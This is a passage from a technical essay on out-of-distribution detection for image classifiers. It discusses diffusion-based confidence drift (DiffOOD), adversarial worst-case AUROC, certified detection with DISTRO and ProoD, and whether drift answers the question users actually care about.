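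Li and colleagues argue that users must decide whether a system should cope with such changes or report them. Hospitals may use different scanners, for example, and a useful classifier should work with all of them. Training a classifier for detection can make this harder. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers, its accuracy on restyled and corrupted images fell by more than 10%. DiffOOD avoids this loss because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Including blurred copies of the training images when training the diffusion model could stop DiffOOD from flagging blurred dogs, because the model would then be less likely to sharpen them.

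### Inputs designed to defeat the detector

AUROC on an ordinary benchmark averages over images that were chosen without a particular detector in mind, so a weakness that affects one image in ten thousand barely changes it. An adversary who knows the detector can search for that one image, or make small changes to an existing image until the detector accepts it as InD. The relevant measure is then the *worst-case* AUROC, computed after each OOD image has been altered, within some limit, to look as InD as possible to the detector.

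ImageNet-O lies between these two situations, because its creators selected images that were hard for a classifier but did not adapt them to diffusion detectors. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 28.6% on this set and DDR has 69.1%. With DenseNet-121, they reach 47.3% and 82.3%, according to Fang and colleagues. The selection may have exploited weaknesses that the two classifiers don't fully share, which would explain the difference. An adversary who knew the classifier, the diffusion model and the detection score could adapt images to all three.

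The random noise in DiffOOD gives some protection, since an adversary cannot predict exactly which x̂ will result. The noise also makes robustness harder to measure, because it can disrupt a standard attack's search even when a better search would succeed. Testing only attacks that ignore the detector is also misleading. Kalita and Singh's consistency score, for example, collapsed under attacks optimised for stability.

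### What certified detection guarantees

A certificate avoids this uncertainty by proving a limit that holds for every attack of a given size. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, prove such a limit for a smoothed classifier, which averages a classifier's predicted probabilities over many noisy copies of an image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the largest averaged probability. If p is greater than 1/2, then for every image closer to the original than

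σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

the largest averaged probability is at most

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. The proof uses the fact that averaging over noise prevents the probability from rising by more than √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance. Multiplying this bound by the permitted distance gives the second term.

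For an OOD image with p = 0.6 and σ = 0.12, no change smaller than 0.03 can raise the averaged confidence above 0.80. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance corresponds to a typical change of 0.0005 in each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, which is far too small to see. A larger p permits a larger distance, but once p exceeds about 0.66, the limit at that distance is above 1 and therefore uninformative, although the slope still gives a useful limit over shorter distances. The certificate is therefore informative for images about which the smoothed classifier is moderately confident. It does not help with an OOD image that the classifier already labels with high confidence, because a detector would accept that image without any attack.

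The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original. In practice it is statistical, because Franco and colleagues estimate p from 10,000 noisy copies and allow a failure probability of 0.001.

The full detector, DISTRO, puts a diffusion model in front of an existing detector called ProoD, which combines a classifier trained on example outliers with a second network that has its own guarantees. The table shows average AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. In the last two columns, each pixel value of an out-of-distribution image may change by up to 0.01.

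| Detector | No attack | Under the attacks tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.6% | 24.5% | 0% |
| ProoD | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

DISTRO's worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed 59.5% and the 83.2% measured under attack, because a stronger attack might do more damage than the ones tried. Adding the diffusion model improved the result under attack by 19 points but did not improve the guarantee, which comes from ProoD's second network. When Franco and colleagues retrained the detectors with the same classifier architecture, the improvement over ProoD shrank to seven points on CIFAR-10 and less than three on CIFAR-100.

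DISTRO has a reported "guaranteed" AUROC of 89.0%, based on the new theorem, compared with 52.4% for ProoD. The DISTRO figure is weaker than its name suggests, because it measures how well the smoothed classifier separates InD from OOD images that nobody has attacked. Both InD and OOD images are ranked by the upper limit on their confidence, and images with p of 1/2 or less get a score of zero. Since the limit rises with p, this is the same as ranking by p itself, apart from the ties at zero.

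None of this certifies DiffOOD. DISTRO denoises in a single step, because repeated steps would destroy information about the image and let the diffusion model determine its content. For σ = 0.12, its formula for the noise level gives ᾱ_t ≈ 0.99, compared with about 0.40 for DiffOOD at t = 300. DISTRO is meant to preserve the image's content, whereas DiffOOD depends on changing it. Drift also depends on the classifier's responses to both x and x̂, and an adversary can influence both. A certificate for drift would have to limit how far apart or close together an adversary can push the two responses, which would at least require smoothing the response to x as well.

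### Whether drift answers the right question

Li and colleagues argue that many failures of OOD detectors have a common cause that better scores cannot remove. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but feature-based detectors measure whether its features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Detectors can therefore miss OOD inputs and flag in-distribution ones, as the striped textures and the photographs with several objects show.

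Combining the two kinds of detector does not help when neither the features nor the logits distinguish the OOD input from in-distribution ones. Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the OOD inputs. In one experiment, a network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

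Generative models are also mismatched to OOD detection, because they learn only the InD density, while the best ranking of inputs also depends on the OOD density. In an example from Li and colleagues, InD and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the InD data has an AUROC of only 85.5%, because it also rejects very low inputs, which are almost never OOD. A very poor model centred far below 0 would reach 92.1%, the best possible value, because its likelihood falls steadily as the input increases.

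The argument also applies to confidence drift. Drift measures how differently the classifier would respond if the diffusion model redrew the input as a member of the predicted class. This doesn't always indicate where the input came from, as the false alarms and missed images above show. The generative version of the argument holds exactly for the one-feature class, because the average drift there is proportional to the distance from the class mean, so its absolute value ranks inputs just as the InD density does. If OOD inputs had mean 3 and the same variance as the class, drift would have an AUROC of 85.5%, while rejecting high logits would give 92.1%.

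One could reply that no detector can meet this standard without knowing something about the OOD inputs. The density ratio is undefined until someone specifies what "different" means, and nobody can do that in an open-ended setting. Every detector then has to rely on a substitute question, and it is useful to compare the errors that different substitutes cause. This reply is fair, but it defends all detectors equally, so it gives no reason to prefer drift.

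A better reply is that drift can use information missing from the classifier's features of x. If a dog and a truck produce the same features, no score computed from those features alone can separate them. But the diffusion model works with the whole image, so the two images can have different denoised counterparts. The classifier's features for those counterparts can then differ, which allows drift to separate the images. In the earlier example with a correlated but ignored feature, inputs with the same logit can likewise have counterparts with different logits.

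An experiment could test whether denoising photographs recovers information that the original features lack. It would adapt the linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained on labelled InD and OOD features to measure lost information. One would train a second classifier on the features of both x and x̂, then compare the two on new images. If the second did clearly better, denoising would be recovering the missing information, and the remaining task would be to find a score that uses it without OOD examples. If the second did no better, even with a more flexible classifier in place of the linear one, changing the drift score would be unlikely to help.
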